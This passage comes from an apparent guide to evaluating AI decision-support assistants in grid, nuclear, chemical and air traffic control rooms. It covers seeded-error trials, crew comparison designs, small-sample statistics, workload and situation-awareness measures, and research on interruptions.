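Crews must also have a way to discover the seeded error in the simulator, or the result will depend on luck. In the example of the missing repair, they could discover the error by phoning the neighbouring control room, as the operators in the invented room do out of habit. The person who plays the neighbour needs to know about the repair and mention it if asked. The NRC requires scripted answers for such roles.

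Crews should know that the assistant can be wrong, as they would in service, but not how many errors to expect or when. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues followed this approach in two experiments on a simulated reactor, reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. They told participants that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect. It was wrong in two of 25 steps in one experiment and in six of 45 in the other.

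The evaluator has to make a difficult compromise on how often the advice is wrong. At the invented assistant's real error rate of 5%, ten seeded errors require 200 recommendations, or five 12-hour shifts in the simulator for each crew, which few companies would pay for. The evaluator could fit the ten errors into 50 recommendations, but then 20% of the advice is wrong, and the crew may begin to check everything. The trial would then make operators look more careful than they will be after months of mostly good advice. Spreading the errors over several training days helps, and the evaluator should report the error rate with the result.

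Trials also need to report results for wrong advice separately. In the second experiment by Watkins and colleagues, participants handled about 96% of the 17 checking steps correctly in the easier condition, which is an average of about 0.7 mistakes per person. Only two of the steps came with wrong advice, and all, some or none of the mistakes could have been on those two. Participants could therefore have missed anywhere from none of the wrong advice to more than a third of it.

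### Comparing crews with and without the assistant

To measure the assistant's effect, the evaluator can have every crew work both with and without it, or give it to only some of the crews. With few crews, the first design is much better. Suppose three crews work with the assistant and three without, and every assisted crew does better than every unassisted one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six crews get the assistant, so this result would happen by chance once in 20 trials. If all six crews work both ways and all six do better with the assistant, that result would happen by chance only once in 64 trials.

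The drawback is that crews carry what they learn in one condition into the other. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of automatic train operation with 26 train drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers in seven runs. Each team worked first without the automation and then with it, on identical scenarios. All three groups said the second round was easier because they already knew the scenarios. Average workload nevertheless rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and trust in automation fell slightly.

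Familiarity should have reduced workload, so it cannot explain the rise. Tiredness or simulator faults might, and because the order was fixed, their effects cannot be separated from that of the automation. Technical problems interrupted some runs and left the team without performance data, so the results mostly record how the operators felt. The team could simulate delays and disruptions, but not an emergency.

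In the invented room, the evaluator would write two equally hard sets of scenarios, so that no crew sees the same scenario twice. Three crews would start with the assistant and three without it, then switch, and three crews would use each set with the assistant. The NRC prefers this balancing to random assignment, which evens out differences only when there are many crews. A gap of a few weeks between the two halves would also help, because a crew that has just caught a planted error will be more suspicious.

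### Professional operators or students

Trained operators are scarce, and taking them off shift is expensive, so the NRC has worked with the University of Central Florida to use students in their place. The students perform simplified versions of the operators' tasks, a principle that *Novices as models of expert operators* calls "equal but different". Watkins and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 45 students and the other with 31. Each student played one reactor operator, while members of the research team played the supervisor and the second operator from a script.

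Using scripted colleagues makes the sessions easy to compare, because every student works with the same ones. It also removes much of what a real crew does, such as spotting a student's mistake or talking a student out of a correct doubt.

Students are useful for questions about attention. In the second experiment, they noticed only 58% of the gauges that fell too low, although they rated their workload as very low. An evaluator might expect professionals to do better, but the result is still a reason to test them. Students are less suitable for testing whether operators reject bad advice, because this often depends on knowledge that students lack, such as how often the neighbouring control room forgets to enter a repair. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on trust may not apply to experienced operators. They also point out that when a plant's design is new, its operators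 have little experience either. For most control rooms, it makes sense to let students help choose between two displays and to reserve the pass-or-fail trial for professionals.

### GridOptions, a trial without wrong advice

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the few AI assistants with a published evaluation in a working control room. The tool checks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, where a line would have to carry more power than it can bear, and proposes several ways to prevent it. Operators see evidence for and against each option and decide themselves. The developers argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

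*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a tool with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time, in the control room. Each operator answered a questionnaire about trust and acceptance and went through 11 small tasks. The researchers recorded whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help, or failed. Nobody failed, and four operators needed no help. Two asked a question only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

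Three of the eight participants then worked freely on a few broader tasks in another session. They filled in two standard questionnaires, the NASA-TLX for their workload and another for the tool's usability. The researchers chose two participants who had done excellently in the earlier tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and a third with weaker results as a check.

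| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |
| Match between actual and intended use | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

The evaluation shows that operators can use the interface to find the congestion, compare the options and see which switches to operate. Every user took part in the 11 tasks, so this result covers all of them, not a sample. The ratings of workload and usability are much weaker evidence, because they come from three people, two of them selected for doing well. The NRC's rules would not allow participants to be selected this way for a validation, although Viebahn and colleagues present their work only as a low-effort user study.

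A workload score of zero is also hard to interpret. It probably reflects the calm of the session as much as the tool. Without a measurement of the same work done without GridOptions, the score can't show that the tool reduced workload. Viebahn and colleagues want the scores to serve as a benchmark for later versions, but no later version can score below zero.

The evaluation cannot reveal over-reliance because it included no poor advice. An operator who examined every option carefully and one who just believed the software could both complete all the tasks. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situation in which the AI gave a less ideal solution. They suggest adding such cases and say that a high workload might change the results. The missing cases also make the trust score hard to interpret. A score of 69.2 could be too high or too low depending on how often the tool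 is wrong, so by itself it does not show whether operators' trust was well calibrated.

Based on the recordings, a trial could plant an error in the exact switching actions, which appear in the last view. Operators sometimes skipped that view because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the advice is sound, but operators could miss a mistake in the proposed actions.

### The NATS framework, a test without a user

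Carvell and colleagues, from the UK air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the software by itself. They adapted an exam from a five-month course for trainee controllers. AI agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the three 30-minute test exercises stay hidden. Instructors grade each run and give written reasons. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory.

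The researchers tested Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four competencies assessed, and Falcon in all but coordination. After changes to its rules, Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination in August, but still failed on safety.

Hawk failed even though its aircraft never came too close to each other. The assessor found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction followed. When setting pass marks, evaluators of other assistants could apply the same standard and count a crew as having missed an error if it follows bad advice, even when no harm results.

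Evaluators should also measure how closely expert graders agree. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.59, which is well above chance, and their scores were as consistent for agents as for trainees. Even so, a decision about safety would need more than one grader.

The test did not cover communication or human factors. Hawk had no controller working with it who might have noticed its six lapses, and the operators using GridOptions had no such lapses to notice. A trial of over-reliance needs both fallible software and a person using it. The simulation described by Pepper and colleagues would allow such a trial, since controllers can watch an agent, see its plans and take over individual aircraft.

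### How much six crews can prove

Suppose each of the six crews in the invented room receives ten seeded errors and rejects them all. These 60 cases without a miss do not prove that crews never miss an error. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^60. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 5%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 5%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, here 3/60 = 5%.

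However, the cases are not independent. A crew with a sceptical supervisor will tend to catch all ten errors, while a trusting crew may miss several. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, here assumed to be 0.2, and divide the number of cases by the *design effect*:

1 + (errors per crew − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 60 cases then count as only about 21, and the upper bound rises to 3/21, or about 14%. The invented room's limit requires crews to reject at least 90% of seeded errors. Even if crews rejected every seeded error in the trial, the managers could not be 95% confident that they meet this limit.

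Giving the same crews more errors hardly helps. Six crews with a correlation of 0.2 never count as more than 30 independent cases, however many errors each receives, which leaves the bound at about 10%. Adding crews helps much more, and eight or nine would be enough if each received ten errors and missed none. The invented room has only six, so the evaluator would have to borrow crews from a similar control room. The managers also need to decide before the trial whether the 90% refers to the observed share or the share the data can prove, because the two can lead to opposite decisions.

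Nuclear specialists have long disagreed about how much such small trials can prove. The theme of the workshop reported by NEA was "reasonable confidence", and O'Hara's list of open problems includes how much testing is enough, how many scenarios to use and how to draw one conclusion from many measures. The NRC sets no minimum number of crews. It asks for the statistical and logical grounds for the conclusion, and for a margin of error because performance may vary more in real use than in the test.

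The logical grounds are usually that crews who cope with the hardest cases will cope with easier ones. This is reasonable for a pump or a display, but less convincing for an AI assistant, whose errors need not become more likely or more obvious as the task gets harder. A crew that catches a subtle mistake during a storm, when everyone is alert, may still miss a crude one on a quiet Sunday.

The strongest reply to the statistical objection is that the six crews are everyone who works in the room, not a sample. If the managers only want to know these crews' average miss rate, and the correlation comes entirely from lasting differences between crews, the 5% bound holds. But for any one crew, the upper bound is much higher: 26% after ten cases without a miss. That crew may be the one on duty when the assistant is wrong. The 5% bound also stops applying once people retire or change crews, and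 it covers only errors like the ten in the trial.

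## Measuring workload and situation awareness

An operator needs spare attention and an accurate picture of the system to catch a wrong recommendation. An assistant can change both, sometimes in opposite directions. Evaluators can't observe either directly, so they have to infer them from operators' reports, behavior and physiological responses.

A good measure of workload rises when workload rises and is unaffected by other changes, such as in room temperature. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU aviation project, calls these properties sensitivity and selectivity. Its other criteria are whether a measure can identify the cause of a change, whether it works at both very low and very high workload, how quickly it responds, and how much it disturbs the work. No single measure meets all these criteria well, so evaluators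 combine several.

### Workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, operators rate six aspects from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on all six. The simple version of the score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, operators also compare the aspects in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each aspect is then weighted by how many times it was picked.

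The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose an operator in the invented control room gives ratings of 80, 10, 85, 40, 75 and 70, in the order above. The average is 60. If the operator picks the six aspects 4, 0, 5, 1, 3 and 2 times, the weighted score is 1,150 ÷ 15, or about 77, because physical demand no longer counts. An evaluator who uses one version for the baseline and the other for the trial could find a 17-point difference even if the operator's ratings stay the same.

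NASA-TLX ratings depend on memory, and people who solved a problem may remember it as easier than it was. Some also misread the performance scale, on which high scores mean poor performance, and give themselves 90 for a job well done. Reporting all six ratings helps because an assistant might reduce time pressure and increase mental demand by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

Short ratings during the task avoid relying on the operator's memory. In one version from air traffic control, a prompt appears every two minutes and the controller presses a key from 1 (under-used) to 5 (overloaded). However, overloaded people ignore prompts. If an operator answers "3" to five prompts and misses five more at the peak, when the correct rating was "5", the recorded average is 3 but the true average is 4. The evaluator should therefore record missed prompts and slow answers as signs of high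 workload.

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves unused. For example, the operator presses a button whenever a small light comes on, and slow or missed responses suggest that little capacity is left. But the light adds work, and some operators will neglect the grid to attend to it. It also competes mainly with other visual tasks, so the test may not register the load of a difficult phone call. A more natural choice is a minor duty that is already part of the job, such as answering a routine call from a power station.

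Pupils widen with mental effort, and the intervals between heartbeats tend to become more regular. But pupils also respond to a brighter screen, and the heart responds to coffee, fear and walking. Evaluators compare each person's readings with their own resting values, which removes differences between people but not these other effects.

Task logs record alarms, commands and opened screens without interrupting operators. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work at Halden that classified operators' workload from such data and from speech. The best models were right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% for single operators. The most useful inputs were the number of alarms and the amount of interaction with the system. An alarm filter changes the number of alarms and a recommendation tool changes the amount of interaction, so a model trained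 before such a tool is installed may misclassify workload afterwards.

Log counts can also support opposite conclusions. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms shows poor perception of the critical one, but when one of their groups acknowledged more alarms than another, they took this as a sign of better alarm management. An evaluator should decide before the trial whether a higher count is good or bad.

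### Situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know at a given moment. The evaluator freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks about the state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. For a power grid, the questions might be which line is closest to its limit, whether the grid could keep running without it, and what the load will be in ten minutes. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's data.

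Freezing the simulation to ask questions interrupts the work, and operators who expect it may start to memorise numbers. A wrong answer doesn't always indicate a problem, because good operators leave some values on the screen and look them up when needed. The choice of questions matters even more when evaluating an AI assistant. If the assistant condenses forty alarms into a summary, at least one question should be about an alarm the summary left out.

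The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulator running and the screens on. The evaluator first asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A long wait before the operator says "ready" suggests high workload. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator knew it or knew where to look. An operator might also get a quick answer by asking the AI assistant, so the evaluator has to record where the answer came from. SPAM can alter what it measures, since a question about a line makes the operator look at that line.

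Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report that some participants found SPAM questions intrusive, especially when they were short of time or facing many alarms. These participants saw the questionnaires after each scenario as a rest. The researchers still thought SPAM gave them better insight than SAGAT or self-ratings would.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves on ten items, usually from 1 to 7. Three items concern the demands of the situation, four the attention they could supply, and three their understanding. The standard formula is:

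SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The obvious weakness of self-rating is that people can't rate their knowledge of things they failed to notice. A less obvious weakness, and a serious one when evaluating AI assistants, is that the formula (understanding minus demand plus supply) includes workload. For example, an operator with an understanding of 15, a demand of 15 and a supply of 18 scores 18. If an assistant lowers demand to 9, but understanding drops to 12 because the operator no longer reads the alarms, the score still rises to 21.

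### Which methods suit a live control room

| Method | In a simulator | In a live control room |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | After each scenario | After a disturbance or a shift |
| Short ratings | Throughout | Only if operators may ignore the prompt |
| Secondary task | Yes | Only duties that already belong to the job |
| Eye tracking | Yes | Rarely, because of the glasses and calibration |
| Heart and skin measures | Yes | With consent, from a watch |
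| Task logs | Yes | Yes |
| SAGAT | Yes | No |
| SPAM | Yes | No |
| SART | After each scenario | After a shift, as weak evidence |

Amazu and colleagues would use NASA-TLX only in drills and training. That restriction is right during a disturbance, but a short form at the end of a shift does not interrupt anyone's work, and TenneT's evaluators have already used NASA-TLX in a working control room. Live data can show within weeks how quiet hours have changed, but disturbances are usually too rare to compare outside the simulator.

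### What the average hides

If 15 of the invented assistant's 40 recommendations arrive during a one-hour disturbance, the other 25 are spread over the remaining 11 hours of the shift. At two minutes each, checking them takes 30 minutes during the disturbance and an average of less than five minutes in each of the other hours. If one operator does all the checking, only half of that person's time is left for managing the grid during the disturbance, when the work needs the most attention.

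The crew's workload ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, might look like this before and after installation:

| Role | Quiet (9 hours) | Planned switching (2 hours) | Disturbance (1 hour) | Shift average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission operator | 30 → 20 | 50 → 45 | 75 → 90 | 37 → 30 |
| Balancing operator | 30 → 20 | 45 → 40 | 70 → 60 | 36 → 27 |
| Shift leader | 25 → 20 | 40 → 40 | 65 → 80 | 31 → 28 |
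| Whole crew | 28 → 20 | 45 → 42 | 70 → 77 | 35 → 28 |

The crew's average workload over the shift falls by 18%, and each operator's average falls too, so a vendor could truthfully report that the assistant reduces everyone's workload. During the disturbance, however, the crew's overall workload rises, so the assistant misses the goal the managers set for it. The balancing operator has less to do because work has moved to the other two operators. The transmission operator's workload is now at 90, which leaves little room for anything unexpected.

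A plot can show this with one panel for each role, the phases along the bottom, and the same vertical scale throughout. A line joins each crew's before and after points. With only six crews, readers can easily see whether most of them changed in the same direction or one crew produced the whole effect. Before looking at the ratings, the evaluator should define the phases by events on the grid, such as the first unplanned loss of a power line. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to set the boundary of the "disturbance" wherever the results look best.

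The quiet hours need as much attention as the disturbance. A fall in the workload score from 28 to 20 may not be a benefit there, because these hours were already easy and people with too little to do stop noticing things, as the students in the reactor experiments by Watkins and colleagues did. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings from driving research as mixed, with some studies reporting an unsuitable level of workload under partial automation and others reporting about the same level as in manual driving.

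Evaluators should treat underload as a separate result. No workload rating marks the point at which a quiet shift becomes dangerous, so they need a second measure, such as how long operators take to notice a small, harmless deviation in a quiet simulator session. If the ratings fall but operators notice the deviation as quickly as before, the crew has probably gained some rest. If operators take longer to notice it, the assistant has made the quiet hours worse.

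### The formaldehyde plant experiments

Researchers in Turin and Dublin ran the most detailed published experiments on these questions, using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their assistant combined two models. One, built from expert knowledge, detected faults, sometimes before the first alarm, and displayed a shortened procedure. The other used reinforcement learning to add an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve. If that setting fell outside the first model's plausible range, participants saw only the range.

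*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* compares participants who had this assistant with others who had only on-screen procedures. All were chemical engineering graduate students with limited industry experience. After an hour of training, they worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The third combined a cooling fault with a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator could repair the fault.

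| Measure | AI group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Match with the prescribed setting | Better |
| Alarms, and plant screens opened | Fewer |
| NASA-TLX workload | Lower |
| SPAM and SART scores | Lower |
| Consequences for the plant | About equal |

The AI group also did better on "overall performance", but this score is derived from recovery time, so it adds little to the first row. The last row matters most to a plant manager. Plant outcomes were on average no better with the assistant, even though participants who had it worked faster and felt less burdened.

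To get these results, the researchers rescaled each measure within each scenario and then averaged the three scenarios for each person. But in the alarm flood alone, the AI group's workload rose and its accuracy fell. The researchers concluded that participants could no longer follow the recommendations precisely once the situation became too complex. They saw two options, which were to let the software act by itself or to handle such situations manually.

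The article's abstract and conclusion report that situation awareness increased with the assistant, but its results and discussion sections report that it was lower. The results section is closer to the data, so the scores were presumably lower. The article also gives a total of 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48, though a difference of one person would hardly change the findings.

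A drop in the scores is much more certain than a drop in awareness itself. The two groups answered different SPAM questions. According to Amazu and colleagues, participants without the assistant had to say which alarm they should verify first and why a certain alarm was active, while those with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Most people got the first question around the sixth minute, but the AI group got it as early as the second, when they had seen less of the fault. The index averaged three aspects of the answers and did not use response times. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the wording or timing of the questions.

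The same wording may also explain why participants who followed the AI's settings more closely had higher SPAM scores. Somebody who has just carried out a suggestion can easily say what it was about, so the higher scores may not mean that following the software improves awareness.

The article prints the formula for SART scores as demand minus supply, which may only be a misprint of the standard formula. If the researchers calculated the scores that way, a lower score would mean that the AI group felt less stretched, and would not measure how well the group understood the plant.

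The physiological measures are ambiguous. The AI group had a slower pulse, which suggests calm, but higher skin conductance, which suggests arousal. They also had smaller pupils and looked at each point for longer. The researchers interpret this as focused, deliberate thinking by people who perhaps found the task less demanding or less engaging. An evaluator would want to know whether the assistant had made the task less demanding, which would be a benefit, or less engaging, which would be a warning sign.

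### Separating the AI from the other changes

AI assistants are often introduced together with new screens and a tidier alarm list, and any improvement is then attributed to the AI alone. Amazu and colleagues' larger experiment avoids this by adding one change at a time. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, equally into four groups and analysed the data of 87. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarm rationalisation, which here meant that the display ranked alarms by importance. The third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI assistant as well. The two-group comparison described above matches the third and fourth groups, so it is not independent confirmation.

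| What the group gained | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked alarms | Fewer alarms | No clear difference | Fewer errors, reactor stable for longer, less accurate settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | More even performance | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI assistant | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, better consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

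The assistant clearly sped people up in the two simpler scenarios, but the plant ended up in a better state only in the second. In the alarm flood, where help would have been most valuable, the assistant made almost no measurable difference, and ranking the alarms helped more. A manager with a fixed budget might reasonably start with the alarm list, although the comparison is tilted a little against the assistant. It was added on top of the other two changes, so it had less left to improve, and with 21 people in each of the last two groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

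Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since about five of the 96 published tests would fall below the usual 5% threshold even if none of the changes had any effect. Only three of the 31 tests for on-screen procedures fell below it, which is weak evidence that those procedures changed anything. The accuracy results also need some caution because the researchers filled six missing values with zeros. They define accuracy as the squared distance from the prescribed setting, so those missing values count as perfect scores.

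Participants' preferences are a separate matter. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, participants with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated the support from their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did.

Observations from the sessions suggest why the assistant helped so little in the flood. Amazu and colleagues saw some participants try to follow the AI's steps and the on-screen procedure at the same time, then give up on the AI when the two seemed to conflict. Others did not notice its suggestions at first. In the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none could ignore the rest, and the assistant gave them more to read.

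### Does more automation mean less awareness?

Faster work, lower workload and lower awareness would fit an older theory, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the image of a tree that falls harder the taller it is. According to the theory, the more of a task the automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Loss of situation awareness is supposed to link the two.

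In 2014, Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the rankings match perfectly, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

| Result | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
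|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these findings. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The awareness results are partly circular, because the researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. An evaluator who does the same can't then use poor awareness to explain why people followed wrong advice.

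The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Agreement rose to +0.68 for normal operation and fell to −0.90 for breakdowns. This finding is highly relevant to control rooms because the same step separates an assistant that explains alarms from one that recommends a response. But the individual results suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students.

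Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results carry over to complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. They then tested the theory with professional operators in a full nuclear simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The software guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, with a manual condition and three degrees of automation. With more automation, crews handled failures no worse and their awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the theory was of little use to designers of complex systems.

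In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the software that guided the operators kept working and gave no bad advice. Reliable software may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, which is consistent with the theory. The experiment also didn't measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during a failure. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

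Another objection is that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew how important each plant value was. According to the reply, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. SAGAT would have tested whether the operator knew its current state. Finally, each condition had only eight crews. Even if automation made no difference, there would be a 14% chance that six or more of the eight crews did worse with it.

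The most convincing objection is the one about what failed. In the formaldehyde plant too, the equipment broke down while the AI's suggestions stayed sound, so those experiments tested the theory only when the AI was working correctly. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the theory applies to complex real workplaces. To test it in the invented control room, the evaluator would freeze the simulator and ask operators the same questions with and without the assistant, then run one scenario in which the assistant gives wrong advice and another in which it stops working.

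## Measuring how operators handle interruptions

Workload ratings cover minutes or hours, so they can miss the seconds in which an operator turns from one task to another and back. Suppose an operator is isolating a line for repair and has finished four of nine switching steps when an alarm sounds. If the operator resumes at step six instead of step five, a switch that the repair crew expects to be open may still be closed. An AI assistant can reduce interruptions by removing alarms or increase them by sending messages, so the evaluator has to count both the alarms removed and the messages added.

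### From the alert to the return

An interruption usually starts with an alert, such as a horn, a ringing phone or a message on the screen. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, call the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task the *interruption lag*. The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the operator's first action on the original task.

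For example, an alarm sounds at 10:00:00. The operator opens it at 10:00:06, finishes handling it at 10:00:26, and carries out the next switching step at 10:00:34. The interruption lag is 6 seconds, the handling time is 20 seconds, and the resumption lag is 8 seconds.

A long interruption lag may mean that the operator finished a step first, which makes it easier to return to the task, or that the operator didn't notice the alert. Some interruptions have no alert, as when an operator stops work to ask the assistant a question. Others are welcome, such as a colleague's warning that the operator is about to open the wrong switch. The evaluator therefore shouldn't expect a good control room to have no interruptions.

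### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat intentions as ordinary memories to explain why people find it hard to return to an interrupted task. They argue that goals compete and that the most active one directs what a person does next, whereas earlier theories often assumed that people keep suspended goals in a special store, with the latest one always on top and ready for use. A goal becomes more active each time the person thinks of it and fades when the person doesn't. Old goals fade slowly and can get in the way of the right one.

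Trafton and colleagues express this in a simplified formula:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time in seconds since the goal was formed. Suppose the operator thought of "step five next" four times before the alarm and returns to the task 36 seconds after forming that goal. Its activation is ln(4/6), or about −0.4. A goal connected with the alarm, formed four seconds ago and retrieved four times since, has an activation of ln(4/2), or about 0.7, so the operator retrieves that goal instead.

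If the operator had thought of step five twice more before turning to the alarm, the step's activation would be ln(6/6) = 0, which is higher but still too low. The remaining activation has to come from a cue, such as a mark beside step five on the screen. The operator must see the cue both before leaving and on returning, because it works through its association with the goal.

Trafton and colleagues tested whether preparing for an interruption helps people resume their task. In their study, 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned simulated tank missions in three 20-minute sessions, each with ten interruptions of about 30 seconds. One group got an eight-second warning before each interruption and the other got none. Based on what people said aloud, the warned group prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 in the other group. The warned group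 also resumed about four seconds sooner in the first session. This advantage was gone by the third session because people without a warning had learned to resume faster.

An eight-second warning that saves four seconds is a poor design, especially since the controls were frozen during the warning. The researchers' model suggests that a warning of one or two seconds would work equally well, but they didn't test this.

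Control rooms pose an additional problem because the system keeps changing while the operator is away. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found in experiments with simple puzzles that people resumed more slowly if visual cues had changed during the interruption. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* argues that returning to air traffic control probably requires different mental processes from returning to a half-written text. An operator may need a few seconds to check what has changed, so the shortest resumption lag isn't necessarily the best.

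Even very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students make seven small decisions in a fixed order, given by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Interruptions that required typing two characters took an average of 2.8 seconds and doubled the rate of steps done out of order. Those that required typing four characters took 4.4 seconds and tripled it. The extra errors occurred on the first step after the interruption, and mistakes within the steps did not increase. Dismissing a message from an assistant may take about as long as these interruptions.

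### Evidence from aviation and nuclear simulators

Latorella (1998), in *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, studied 14 airline pilots in a simulator. While the pilots worked through a procedure before descent, air traffic control told them to enter a new approach into the flight computer. The instruction came either by voice or as text on a screen, and it interrupted the pilots while they were either listening to recorded airport information or reading a status page.

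| Interrupted task | Instruction | Time to acknowledge | Further delay before starting | Errors in the new task, per run | Errors in the interrupted procedure, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Spoken | 11.9 s | 12.0 s | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 s | 23.7 s | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Reading | Spoken | 7.9 s | 10.2 s | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 s | 11.0 s | 0.11 | 0.21 |

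Pilots who received spoken instructions while listening made about one error per run in the interrupted procedure, far more than with any other combination. Text instructions prevented most of these errors, but pilots who were listening took about twice as long to start on a text instruction. The time pilots took to resume the procedure did not differ reliably between the combinations, so an evaluator who measured only resumption lag would have missed the errors. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because the study had 14 pilots and used a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

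*Understanding Flight Deck Task Management* reports that Latorella found over 50% more errors in interrupted procedures than in uninterrupted ones. The pilots also tended to speed up on the remaining steps. An evaluator who measured only the total time might mistake this for efficiency.

A newer experiment seems to contradict Latorella's result for text. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that visual interruptions lowered situation awareness more than spoken ones, and that interruptions did more harm when they used the same sense as the main task. This implies that text is a bad way to interrupt someone who is reading a screen, but that combination produced the fewest errors in Latorella's experiment. Zhou and colleagues used the SART self-rating, which mixes awareness with workload, while Latorella counted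 errors, which are better evidence for choosing between spoken and written prompts.

Controllers and grid operators often have to postpone an action, and an interruption may make them forget it. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, interrupted students who had postponed resolving a conflict between two aircraft. Interrupting them with a blank screen slowed their return to the task. They were more likely to forget the conflict altogether when the interruption was another air traffic task than when it was a blank screen. Dolan (2018) reports in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* that the interruptions lasted 27 seconds and that the researchers expect trained controllers to forget far less often.

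In a follow-up, *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland et al., 2019), students had to remember an unusual key press when a certain aircraft left their sector. Interruptions of the same length made no difference here, perhaps because the aircraft stayed on the display and flashed when it was time to act. But students forgot more often as the total wait grew from 37 to 117 seconds. While waiting, they also missed more conflicts between other aircraft. An assistant that recommends an action "in two minutes" could create the same burden, unless it reminds the operator when the time comes.

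In the same experiment, 70% of the students said that interruptions had added more difficulty to this task than to any other, although the data showed no effect. Evaluators should therefore not rely on operators' impressions to find out which tasks interruptions make harder.

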